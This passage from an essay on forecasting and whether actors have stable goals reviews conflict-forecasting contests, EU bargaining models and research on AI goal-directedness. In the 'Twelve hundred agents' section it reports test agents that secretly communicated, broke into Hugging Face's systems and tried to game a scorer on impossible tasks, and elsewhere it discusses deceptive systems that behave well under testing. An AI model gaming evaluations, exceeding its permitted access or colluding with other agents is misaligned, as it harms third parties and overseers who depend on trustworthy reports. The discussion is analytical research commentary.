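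Berry and Fowler found that leaders' effects were clearly distinguishable from chance in some settings but not in others. Their method can be used in far more settings than one that depends on leaders' deaths, but it gives weaker evidence about causes. For example, if shareholders always dismiss the chief executive when profits start to fall, profits will change along with chief executives even if none of them made a difference.

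### How much room the role leaves

Traders in an auction have very little freedom. A seller who asks for too much loses the sale, and a buyer who bids too little goes without, so the overall result barely depends on how clever either of them is. A democratic leader has more freedom but still needs votes, a budget and the cooperation of courts, while an autocrat may need only a loyal army. In the results from both markets and states, individuals matter more when rules and rivals constrain them less. This is what we would expect from Satz and Ferejohn's argument that competition makes goals easy to infer.

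The evidence is better for the part about rules than for the part about rivals. Comparing autocracies with democracies shows what happens when the rules are looser, but it doesn't test the effect of rivals, because a country can grow slowly for decades without a rival taking it over. If Dafoe is right that competition overrides choice only when a rival can reach those who refuse to adapt, leaders should matter less in countries under serious threat. Testing that would require grouping leaders' deaths by how threatened each country was, and the groups might be too small to show a difference.

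Even the autocrats in these studies faced limits. Mao, for example, had foreign enemies and rivals in his own party. No leader in the data was as unconstrained as the head of a singleton would be, so the studies may underestimate how much such a person's goals would matter.

### Decisions that come once

All these tests rely on repetition. Traders complete thousands of trades, and a country has a growth figure every year. Some of the decisions that could matter most for the long-term future are rare, so averages would not show who was likely to make them badly.

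Suppose a reckless leader has a 0.1% chance each year of starting a nuclear war, and a cautious one has a 0.01% chance. Over a century, a country that always chose reckless leaders would have a 10% chance of starting one, compared with 1% for a country that always chose cautious ones. But if all 57 leaders in Jones and Olken's study had been reckless, and someone had watched each of them for five years, there would still have been a 75% chance of seeing no nuclear war, the same result one would expect if they had all been cautious.

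For such decisions, historians have to rely on single cases. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. If so, who was on that submarine mattered enormously, even though the navy's rules and the rivalry between the two countries would have been the same without Arkhipov. Historians can't test this, because they can't repeat the crisis with a different officer.

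## Which kind of model has predicted better?

Researchers can describe a real dispute to people who don't know how it ended and ask them to predict the outcome. They can also feed the same political decisions or economic data into rival models. These tests show which features have improved forecasts over a few months or years, but they don't compare a pure agent description with a pure process description, because most of the models mix the two.

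### Students against game theorists

In 1999 New Zealand split its state electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private competitor, wanted to know how the new market would work, so its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a simulation. The executives behaved so differently from how they expected real managers to behave that Contact ignored the simulation's prediction, which turned out to be right. The company also tried game theory and found it "no help at all".

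Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tells this story and compares the methods on six real conflicts. In one, a steel company's managers had to decide whether to buy two new plants, one or none. In another, nurses were on strike over pay. Every forecaster read the same description and chose from the same list of possible decisions. Some students picked the outcome they thought most likely. Green also wrote to 558 game theorists, 21 of whom sent forecasts. Other participants, mostly students, each took a role and negotiated with the other characters, often for about an hour. Their group's decision counted as its forecast.

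The students who used their own judgement were right 28% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the role-players 64%. Random guessing would have scored 27%. The game theorists' lead over the first group of students came from one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. In that case, the game theorists were right 84% of the time and the role-players 76%. But the consumers on the other side of the conflict weren't represented, so the board had nobody to negotiate with. In his commentary *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong points out that in the five cases where opposing parties did interact, the game theorists scored 28% and the role-players 61%.

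Other commentators suggested that game theorists might do better on different kinds of conflict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three cases of kinds that game theorists had chosen to study: the takeover, the pay grade and the river. They appear in this table, which gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

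| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand money from the Dutch government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steel company considers new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
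| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players did best in all eight. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, managers and others with an interest in conflicts mostly expected game theorists to do best, with a median guess of 50%, against 40% for role-players. Experience didn't help the game theorists, since those with less than five years of it were right 38% of the time and the rest 29%.

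Using the most common answer for each conflict as the prediction improved the role-players' record further, to seven right out of eight, compared with three for the game theorists. In the takeover case, only four of the ten groups were right, but theirs was still the most common answer.

These results are better evidence about game theorists than about game theory, because Green found no sign that the theorists had built formal models, and they typically spent less than an hour on each case. When students rated the game theorists' explanations, the forecasts that showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time and the others 33%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was also small, at eight conflicts. For six of them, the researchers listed the possible decisions after the real dispute was over, whereas someone facing a new dispute would first have to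 think of the right outcome.

### Why acting it out works

Negotiators are often advised to imagine a dispute from the other side. Green and Armstrong tested this advice in *Role Thinking* by asking people to think about how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, and then to predict the decision. Second-year students were right 33% of the time, and naval postgraduates, whom the study counted as experts, were right 31% of the time. Guessing would have scored 28%. Groups that acted out the same conflicts scored 60%.

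So the advantage seems to come from the interaction itself. Suppose a pay dispute goes through four rounds, and a clever observer has a 75% chance of predicting each move. Her chance of predicting all four is only $0.75^4$, or 32%. A role-player doesn't have to predict the next offer, because someone across the table makes it. He may still respond differently from the real negotiator, but several routes can lead to the same settlement. Armstrong's explanation is that more realistic methods forecast conflicts better. Neither explanation has direct proof. Extra time to think is an unlikely alternative, since game theorists who spent longer on a case did no better.

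How Green assigned the roles seems to have mattered little. In eight of the steel company groups, he asked for "natural leaders" to play the chairman and for people good with numbers to play the finance director or chief planner. Five of these groups predicted the decision, as did five of the nine groups in which he assigned roles at random. Students with no experience of running a steel company could stand in for its managers once they had roles and could argue with one another.

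That result counts against the view that forecasting a conflict requires a close study of the individuals involved. It also counts against leaving goals out, because the role descriptions gave the students their goals. Attempts to predict the outcome from the parties' goals by reasoning alone failed.

### A formula for political bargaining

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has built a computer model for that kind of reasoning. His expected-utility model starts from a list of everyone who will try to influence a decision. It uses three numbers for each of them, which represent where their preferred outcome falls on a scale, how much power they have, and how much they care about the issue (which he calls salience). Experts on the country or organisation usually supply these numbers.

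The program then considers the actors in pairs. Suppose A is thinking of pressing B to accept A's position. In the model, B resists with a probability equal to B's salience, $s$, and otherwise gives in. If B resists, A wins with a probability $p$ that depends on how much power each side's supporters have. If success is worth 10 to A and defeat costs 10, a simplified version of A's expected gain is

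$$s\,[10p - 10(1-p)] + 10(1-s)$$

If B cares moderately ($s = 0.5$) and A's side is slightly stronger ($p = 0.6$), the gain is 6, so A makes the demand. If B cares as much as possible ($s = 1$) and A's side is weaker ($p = 0.4$), the gain is −2, so A leaves B alone. The full model also accounts for what would happen if A did nothing and how willing each actor is to take risks. The program makes this calculation for every pair, moves the actors who give way, and starts another round. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004) explain in *Bargaining in the European Union* that the deals between pairs aren't binding, so an actor can abandon one when a better opportunity comes up.

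Supporters often say the model is right 90% of the time, a figure that comes from the CIA's use of an early version called Policon. Stanley Feder, who assessed Policon there, reported that its forecasts were accurate about 90% of the time, but he reported the same figure for the agency's traditional analysis. He thought Policon's advantage was that its forecasts were more detailed and less vague.

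The CIA's analysts also supplied Policon's inputs: what each faction wants, how strong it is and how much it cares. Those inputs already include most of what a forecaster needs, so the calculation might add very little. One way to test this is to put the same numbers into a much simpler formula.

### Sixty-six European proposals

*The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson and colleagues, tested many models on the same decisions, which concerned 66 proposals by the European Commission. Experts on each proposal estimated the positions of the member states, the Commission and the European Parliament, and how much the issues mattered to each of them. Procedural models calculate what each actor can get under the formal rules on who proposes, who may amend and how many votes are needed. Bargaining models assume that the actors settle the matter in negotiations before they vote.

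Suppose three states have to decide how much of a cigarette packet a health warning should cover. State A wants 20%, B wants 30% and C wants 60%, and any two can outvote the third. A simple voting model predicts 30%, because B and C would vote for it over anything lower, and A and B over anything higher. The book's compromise model instead takes an average of the positions $x_i$, weighted by each actor's power $p_i$ times its salience $s_i$:

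$$x = \frac{\sum p_i s_i x_i}{\sum p_i s_i}$$

If the states have equal power but their salience is 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the prediction is 46%, because C cares most. If C also had twice the power of each other state, the prediction would be 51%.

This average has a basis in bargaining theory. Suppose that each actor would gain $K$ from a deal at its ideal point compared with no deal, and loses $s_i(x - x_i)^2$ as the deal moves away from that point. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the actors' gains, each raised to the power $p_i$, which is the same as maximising

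$$\sum p_i \ln\left(K - s_i(x-x_i)^2\right)$$

If $K$ is large, so that failing to agree would be far worse than any likely deal, each logarithm is close to $\ln K - s_i(x-x_i)^2/K$. The best deal then minimizes $\sum p_i s_i (x-x_i)^2$, which makes it the weighted average.

The compromise model predicted best. *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén 2006), the book's concluding chapter, reports that bargaining models did better than procedural ones as a group, and that mixed models did worse the more procedure they included. Bueno de Mesquita's model did only slightly better than the procedural models and much worse than the compromise model. It had matched or slightly beaten the compromise model in an earlier test on a smaller set of European decisions, a result Schneider and colleagues attribute to luck. Even the plain average of the actors' positions, which ignores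 power and salience, often beat models with a more solid theoretical basis.

That supports the criticism that much of the model's accuracy comes from the experts' estimates, at least for this kind of decision. The extra calculations about threats made the forecasts worse than a weighted average.

Schneider and colleagues attribute the result to a habit of consensus. Officials in Brussels try to get everyone's agreement even when the rules would let a majority outvote the rest. Allies also change from one issue to the next, so a state that exploits its voting power may later need the losers' support. When Cyprus held out against a deal on talks with Turkey in 2004, the French president, Jacques Chirac, reportedly told its leader that this was not how the EU did business. A procedural model treats each decision as if it were the last, so it predicts that states will take whatever the rules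 allow.

The result doesn't favour goals over institutions in general. The compromise model requires data on what each actor wants, but it calculates their power from the voting rules, and it works because of an unwritten rule about sharing. It also treats France or the Parliament as a single actor with a single position, as List and Pettit would allow. It leaves out the order of moves, which would have mattered more in a less cooperative legislature.

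Researchers have questioned these comparisons on several grounds. Junge and Koenig (2007) note that some tests of procedural models left out salience and the states' different numbers of votes, which may have distorted the findings. *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, a comment on earlier results from the project, asks whether the measurements suited every theory equally well. Errors in the experts' estimates are less of a worry, since *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error* (2014) found that the bargaining models still predicted better despite them. A more serious problem is that the data include only proposals that led to a decision. If the Commission withdrew a proposal because nobody would compromise, that case never counted against the compromise model.

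### An economy of simulated households

Economists have compared models with even less in common. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), Sebastian Poledna and colleagues simulated the Austrian economy with millions of units, including one for every resident and every firm. The simulated firms estimate growth and inflation from recent figures, then set prices and output by simple rules rather than searching for the best possible plan. The team took most of the model's numbers from census data, national accounts and records of what each industry buys from the others, which left less room to adjust the simulation until it fit the past.

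Poledna and colleagues tested the simulation's forecasts, up to three years ahead, against two standard kinds of model. In one, households and firms have stable goals and plan ahead to achieve them, while random shocks disturb the economy. The other uses statistics to project variables such as output and inflation from their own recent values, without representing any actors. The simulation could compete with both. Poledna and colleagues say no earlier agent-based model of a whole economy had done so.

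Later work has done more to extend the approach than to test it independently. Cars Hommes, one of the model's creators, and colleagues built a Canadian version at the Bank of Canada and tested it against the same two kinds of competing model. Researchers at the Bank of Italy worked with Poledna to rewrite the original as free software, called BeforeIT, so others can rerun it easily. A stronger test would be for economists with no stake in the model to publish forecasts from it before the outcomes are known.

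We learn little about what drives an economy when such different models predict equally well. Output changes slowly in most years, so a model that captures its recent momentum will do fairly well whether it represents people as planners, as rule-followers or not at all. As with the random traders, the overall result may not depend much on how individuals think. The simulation's advantage is its detail. It can show which industries would suffer in a lockdown, and Poledna and colleagues used it to estimate the effects of Austria's COVID-19 restrictions.

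### Simulated people

The households in that simulation follow rules that a programmer wrote. A newer method uses language models to imitate particular people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person. On a standard social survey, the simulated people gave the same answers as the real ones about 69% of the time. The real people repeated their own answers only 81% of the time when asked again two weeks later, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. Simulations based only on age, sex, race and political views scored about 71% on the same measure.

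In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a harder test. They built "digital twins" of members of an American survey panel from extensive data on each person, then compared the people with their twins on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answer and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people. The twins also varied less than the people did. Detailed personal data slightly improved predictions of who would score higher than whom, but did little to improve predictions of exact answers or the group's average.

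The two results aren't directly comparable, because matching one of a few survey answers is a different task from predicting how people differ in a new experiment. Together they suggest that a good score on familiar survey questions doesn't carry over to unfamiliar situations, the ones a forecaster usually cares about.

Training a model on people's choices can improve its predictions. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than existing psychological models did. But Wei Liu and Nai Ding soon questioned whether it understood the tasks. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always pick one particular option, Centaur often still chose as people had in the original experiment. It may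 have learned the usual patterns of choice without connecting them to what people were trying to do. Such a model could fail when goals change, even if it had predicted very well until then.

None of these studies tests the effect of letting people with conflicting aims respond to one another, which helped most in Green's experiments. Accurately predicting how a thousand people will answer a survey is not enough to forecast what they will do together.

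### From three years to three centuries

All these forecasts cover a few days to a few years, and some errors that would ruin a longer forecast barely show in that time. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the rules a model relies on stop holding, because a norm breaks down or a new kind of actor appears. The model has a 94% chance of still applying after three years, so a three-year test could hardly distinguish it from a model whose rules last forever. But its chance of still applying falls to 13% after a hundred years and 0.2% after three hundred.

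Short tests are also biased against explanations based on selection. The 1% growth advantage that would matter so much over five centuries adds up to only about 3% in three years, which ordinary fluctuations would hide.

Models that start from actors' goals have a different difficulty, because they need information that is unavailable for the distant future. The compromise model requires every actor's position, power and salience. An expert can estimate these for a vote next spring, but not for the governments of 2300, which nobody can interview or identify. A role-play has the same problem, since someone has to write the roles.

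A few records do cover longer periods. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage in the short run. So a method that fails over five years probably shouldn't be trusted over twenty-five, though success over five years is weaker evidence that a method will work over twenty-five.

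There are too few cases to compare how well the two kinds of model predict over centuries. Green could add three disputes to his sample in a few years, but anyone testing hundred-year forecasts of the world economy would have only two or three separate centuries with good figures. Modellers could try to predict 1900 using only what was known in 1800, but they already know about railways and the British Empire, and would find it hard to keep that knowledge out of their models.

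Forecasters of the long-term future can reasonably take advice about method from these contests. They should compare any elaborate model with a simple average, and be suspicious of a chain of reasoning about how rivals will respond to one another. But the scores themselves can't be applied to the long-term future, because none of the contests involved an actor powerful enough to ignore everyone else. The closest was the drug company's board, which had nobody to negotiate with. That was the only conflict in which the game theorists beat the role-players, but one case is too few to show how well goals would predict a singleton's behaviour.

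## Do AI systems behave as agents with stable goals?

Many people who expect a single actor to escape competition think it will be an AI system. Such a system's goals could shape the long-term future only if the system has stable goals, and researchers have started to measure whether existing systems have them.

### Goals as a design choice

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a combination of intelligence (the ability to gain and use knowledge), affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal), each a matter of degree. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and its designers could have trained it to prefer losing. Designers have no comparable choice with a program that estimates White's chance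 of winning, because the evidence determines the best estimate.

By this definition, a language model that has only learned to predict human text isn't goal-directed. Companies usually add goals afterwards by training the model to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. But a user can also build an agent around a model that hasn't had this training, by writing a goal into its input and acting on its output. The model will continue the text roughly as a person with that goal would.

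Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers can build AI systems without goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that receives a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right. It would carry no goals over from one question to the next. They admit that someone could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach some goal, acting on the answers and reporting the results back to it. So whether there is an agent depends on how people use the system as well as how it is built.

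Each developer can choose how autonomous to make its AI systems, but the industry as a whole may not have that choice. Bengio and colleagues think competition between companies and between countries is selecting for more autonomous systems. If so, a process that no developer controls explains why AI systems have goals at all, much as competition explains why firms pursue profit.

### Asking a model what it prefers

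Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a language model's preferences fit together. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), they described two outcomes in words, asked the model which it preferred, and repeated this for many pairs. They asked in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, chosen so that the following formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

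$$P(\text{model prefers } x \text{ to } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ has an average utility of 1 and $y$ of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time. A hundred outcomes make 4,950 pairs, but the formula describes them all with 200 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. If the formula fits well, it captures a real pattern in Dennett's sense, unlike the utility function constructed to fit a robot that only twitches.

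The formula fitted the preferences of more capable models better, and those preferences were less often circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). A model that chose by tossing a coin would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but Mazeika and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of sets for the largest models. They concluded that models develop more coherent values as they become more capable.

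Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found much less stable answers in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They showed that the values models express can change with the format of a question, and that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues didn't predict its agreement on others. They warned that narrow experiments can mislead. Forcing a choice could have this effect, because a model that treats two outcomes as equal still has to pick one. If the wording always leads it to the same choice, the result looks like a preference.

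Both findings could be correct. A model might answer consistently within each way of asking but give different answers from one to another. We would then have a utility function for each questionnaire and no way of knowing which, if any, would guide the model's actions. Capable models may also have learned which outcomes people generally prefer, and could report them reliably without tending to bring them about.

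### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that don't

A system that pursues the wrong goal should tend to make the same kind of error each time, while the errors of a system without a settled goal should vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their errors into squared bias and variance. The split follows Shmueli's formula for forecasts but omits the noise term. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

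In one experiment, models had to repair software, and automated tests checked the repairs. If a model passes a test in a fraction $p$ of its runs, its error on that test is $1-p$, of which $(1-p)^2$ is bias and $p(1-p)$ is variance. Suppose three models each face two tests:

| | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Always | Never | 50% | 0% |
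| Model B | Half the time | Half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Model C | 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 10% | 90% |

Models A and B have the same score, but only A always fails in the same way. C is the most reliable and also the most "incoherent", because its rare failures are all exceptions to what it usually does. A may fail test 2 because the problem is too hard, so low incoherence doesn't show that a model has a wrong goal.

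Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Variance made up more of the error on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When they split the runs of a single task at the median length, variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer runs, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were no more consistent and sometimes less, though this trend was noisy.

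In a simpler experiment that suggests how scale might have this effect, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

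*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment doesn't establish the conclusion about longer reasoning. Difficult questions could make a model both reason for longer and answer less consistently. Comparing runs of the same question removes that problem, but a run may still be long because the model got stuck early on. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore seems more likely to result from a model's difficulties than to cause them.

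In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM objects to measuring incoherence as the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias is 0.000001, almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely "incoherent". But it is hardly ever wrong, and its score gives us no reason to think it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. He also objects that the paper assumes away AI systems that deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that a deceptive system would consistently produce an outcome we don't want, so its failures would count as bias. That lets us classify such failures once we see them, but a system that behaved well whenever someone tested it wouldn't produce any during the experiment.

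The result also depends on what the models learned to aim for. Hägele and colleagues believe that, for the tasks they used, the training goals were close to the intended ones. Where the training goal is wrong, they worry that bias will dominate, because a more capable model will pursue the wrong goal more reliably. Their forecast of accidents therefore doesn't extend to models that have learned to get a good score by any available means.

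### The survey behind the theory

The idea that greater intelligence brings less coherence came from a 2023 survey by Sohl-Dickstein, which covered institutions as well as AI. Four people drew up lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five others ranked the whole list by intelligence. Another six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entry's behaviour could be explained as trying to maximise one fixed utility function. Hägele and colleagues report that, in every category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

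If the rankings are right, forecasters should be most reluctant to attribute a single utility function to the most capable companies and states. But the rankings reflect the impressions of eleven people, who may have known more about the intelligent entries and so thought of more examples of those entries behaving inconsistently.

In a discussion under *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one commenter compared their present life with their infancy. As a baby they had about five possible actions and used them mainly to get food and sleep, whereas they now have many interests that they don't coordinate well. Yet an adult can achieve almost any particular goal better than a baby can. A more intelligent system could likewise be harder to describe by a single overall goal and still be more effective at whichever goal it is currently pursuing.

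### Keeping to a goal

Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness itself. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy, meaning a rule that says what to do in every situation. One way is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a goal at random and then find a policy that serves it nearly as well as possible. A program examines a finished policy and estimates the probability $q$ that it came from a goal. If both origins were equally likely to begin with, the policy's goal-directedness is

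$$G = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

so an estimate of 80% gives a score of 4. As in the agent-or-device calculation, the score depends on which alternatives the observer considers. In artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the best clue was whether the policy stayed where it was. Goal-directed policies did so less often and could reach more states, which fits the idea that keeping options open helps with many goals.

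Xu and Rivera also trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, with feedback on either a few words of each text or all of them. A classifier could usually identify which kind of feedback the models had received from their internal activity, even when they had learned from different data. This shows that training leaves traces in a model, but the researchers only assumed that sparse feedback resembles having a distant goal.

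In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues tested whether models use their full ability to pursue a goal they are given. They measured how well a model did on the parts of a task, used this to estimate how well it should do on the whole task, and compared the estimate with its actual performance. Most models did worse than estimated, and urging them to try harder had only a moderate effect.

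Goals can also drift. Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing aims. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, but every model they tested drifted to some extent. These experiments concern goals that a user sets at the start of a session. Nobody has tested whether an AI system can keep the same goal for centuries while acquiring new knowledge, as a singleton would have to.

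### AI as a technology

Some researchers think it is a mistake to describe AI systems as agents and then look for their goals. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare language models with writing, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. A language model summarises what millions of people have written, much as the price of wheat summarises what thousands of traders know about harvests and demand. On this account, forecasters should study who gains and who loses when people rely on language models, as historians have done for the printing press.

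Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the view of AI as a separate species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity, which transformed factories only after owners had spent decades reorganising them. They expect organisations to adopt AI gradually too, and to keep control of it by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. A system would normally have to prove reliable in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones.

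AI systems could be social technologies and still have goals. Bureaucracies are social technologies, and List and Pettit would count some of them as agents. But describing AI systems as agents leads to different predictions about what happens when someone imposes a rule. Traders look for ways around a price ceiling, which prices themselves don't do. If AI systems resemble prices, good rules will usually be enough, but if they resemble traders, we also have to ask what they are trying to achieve.

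*Distributional AGI Safety*, which Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, combines the two approaches. They suggest that general intelligence could first appear in a network of AI agents that have different skills and are not generally intelligent individually. In that case, aligning each agent would not be enough. Tomašev and colleagues propose running such agents in controlled markets, with records of what the agents do, reputations they can lose, and human oversight.

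### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began communicating on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

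Many of the agents had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They also believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how that scorer worked. They spent days trying to get past this check, though as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not running it.

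Attributing goals and beliefs to the agents explains this behavior well. Anyone who knew only the real scoring rules would have expected them to stop much earlier. They kept going because they were trying to pass and were wrong about what passing required. A shared goal also explains why so many agents with different tasks worked in the same direction.

The agents' interests weren't identical, though, because each had its own task and a limited budget for completing it. One gave up an experiment that might have helped the others, because running it could have ruined its own chance of passing. Another, with a large budget left, hesitated over a similar sacrifice but agreed after others urged it to. When one of the investigators wrote about the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a reader suggested that each system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task. That explains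 a good deal, since many of the agents that took such risks had little left to lose, but it doesn't explain why some shared information they could never use themselves. Wijk and colleagues found a general inclination to help "peers", and one researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations.

The incident also looks like one of Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, because the group kept going while its leaders changed, as on the walk to the restaurant. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. The main early organiser handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others took over much of the coordination during the attack. Some agents independently invented the same way of organising messages.

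But about 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Replacing a leader with its own copy doesn't show whether a different kind of agent would have done the same. To find out, someone would have to repeat the test, under much better containment, with models that had learned different habits. Activity on the board did fall sharply after many runs ended on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that investigators had identified. But the attack had also produced little of use by then, so it isn't clear how much losing the coordinators mattered.

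The board had some features of a group agent. Members accepted assignments, asked one another to hold off, and could veto a plan. In one case, an agent waited for another agent that had stopped responding, announced a countdown and took over only when nobody objected. In another, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and then went ahead. The board was more organised than the strangers on the beach, but no procedure settled what it would do as a whole, so it was less organised than a company. It reached several goals that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. Tomašev and colleagues had predicted something like this for agents with different skills, but the agents on the board were mostly copies.

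A group of copies of one model could behave more consistently than each copy does alone. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one model, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. If a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3, variance makes up 75% of the error in a single answer but only about 9% of the error in an average of 32. The agents on the board didn't average their answers, and they influenced one another, so the calculation doesn't apply directly. But they checked one another's results and adopted what worked, so a tendency they all shared, such as looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, could show up clearly in the group even if each agent was erratic.

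It is unclear how coordinated the agents were. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though copies of it had taken part. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about and may have made the group look more impressive than it was. They also didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

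Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly describe the incident as a security failure with familiar remedies, such as better isolation and closer monitoring. But the incident is harder to reconcile with the view that language models only summarise what people have written, because hundreds of agents that OpenAI had built from such models treated the rules of a test as obstacles. In this respect, the agents behaved more like traders responding to a price ceiling than like prices.

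None of this shows that any agent had a goal beyond the test. Whatever an agent was trying to do ended with its run, but some of the board's practices lasted longer. After the period Wijk and colleagues studied, another set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method that earlier agents had devised for proving who sent a message.

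## Could well-informed actors stop a harmful process?

Once OpenAI worked out in July 2026 that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, it moved to contain them. A company can contain agents it runs itself. It is harder to see who would stop a process that involves thousands of companies and several states, each of which would lose by stopping first. People who think well-informed actors would stop such a process mostly want to improve the actors, above all by building honest AI systems that do what their users intend, while people who doubt it want to change the rules the actors compete under.

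The two sides debated this question in the comments on Critch's March 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In it, Critch tells the story of the Production Web, in which automated companies gradually push people out of the economy. Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy all objected.

### What happened to the shareholders?

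Christiano asked why the companies' owners end up with nothing. A company whose AI systems served its shareholders would still automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But the profits would go to the shareholders, who could spend them on food, clean water or anything else. In Critch's story, the companies keep securing electricity for their machines while people run out of oxygen, so Christiano concluded that their AI systems must be badly misaligned. Kosoy agreed, and saw the story as an ordinary alignment failure that happens in many companies at once.

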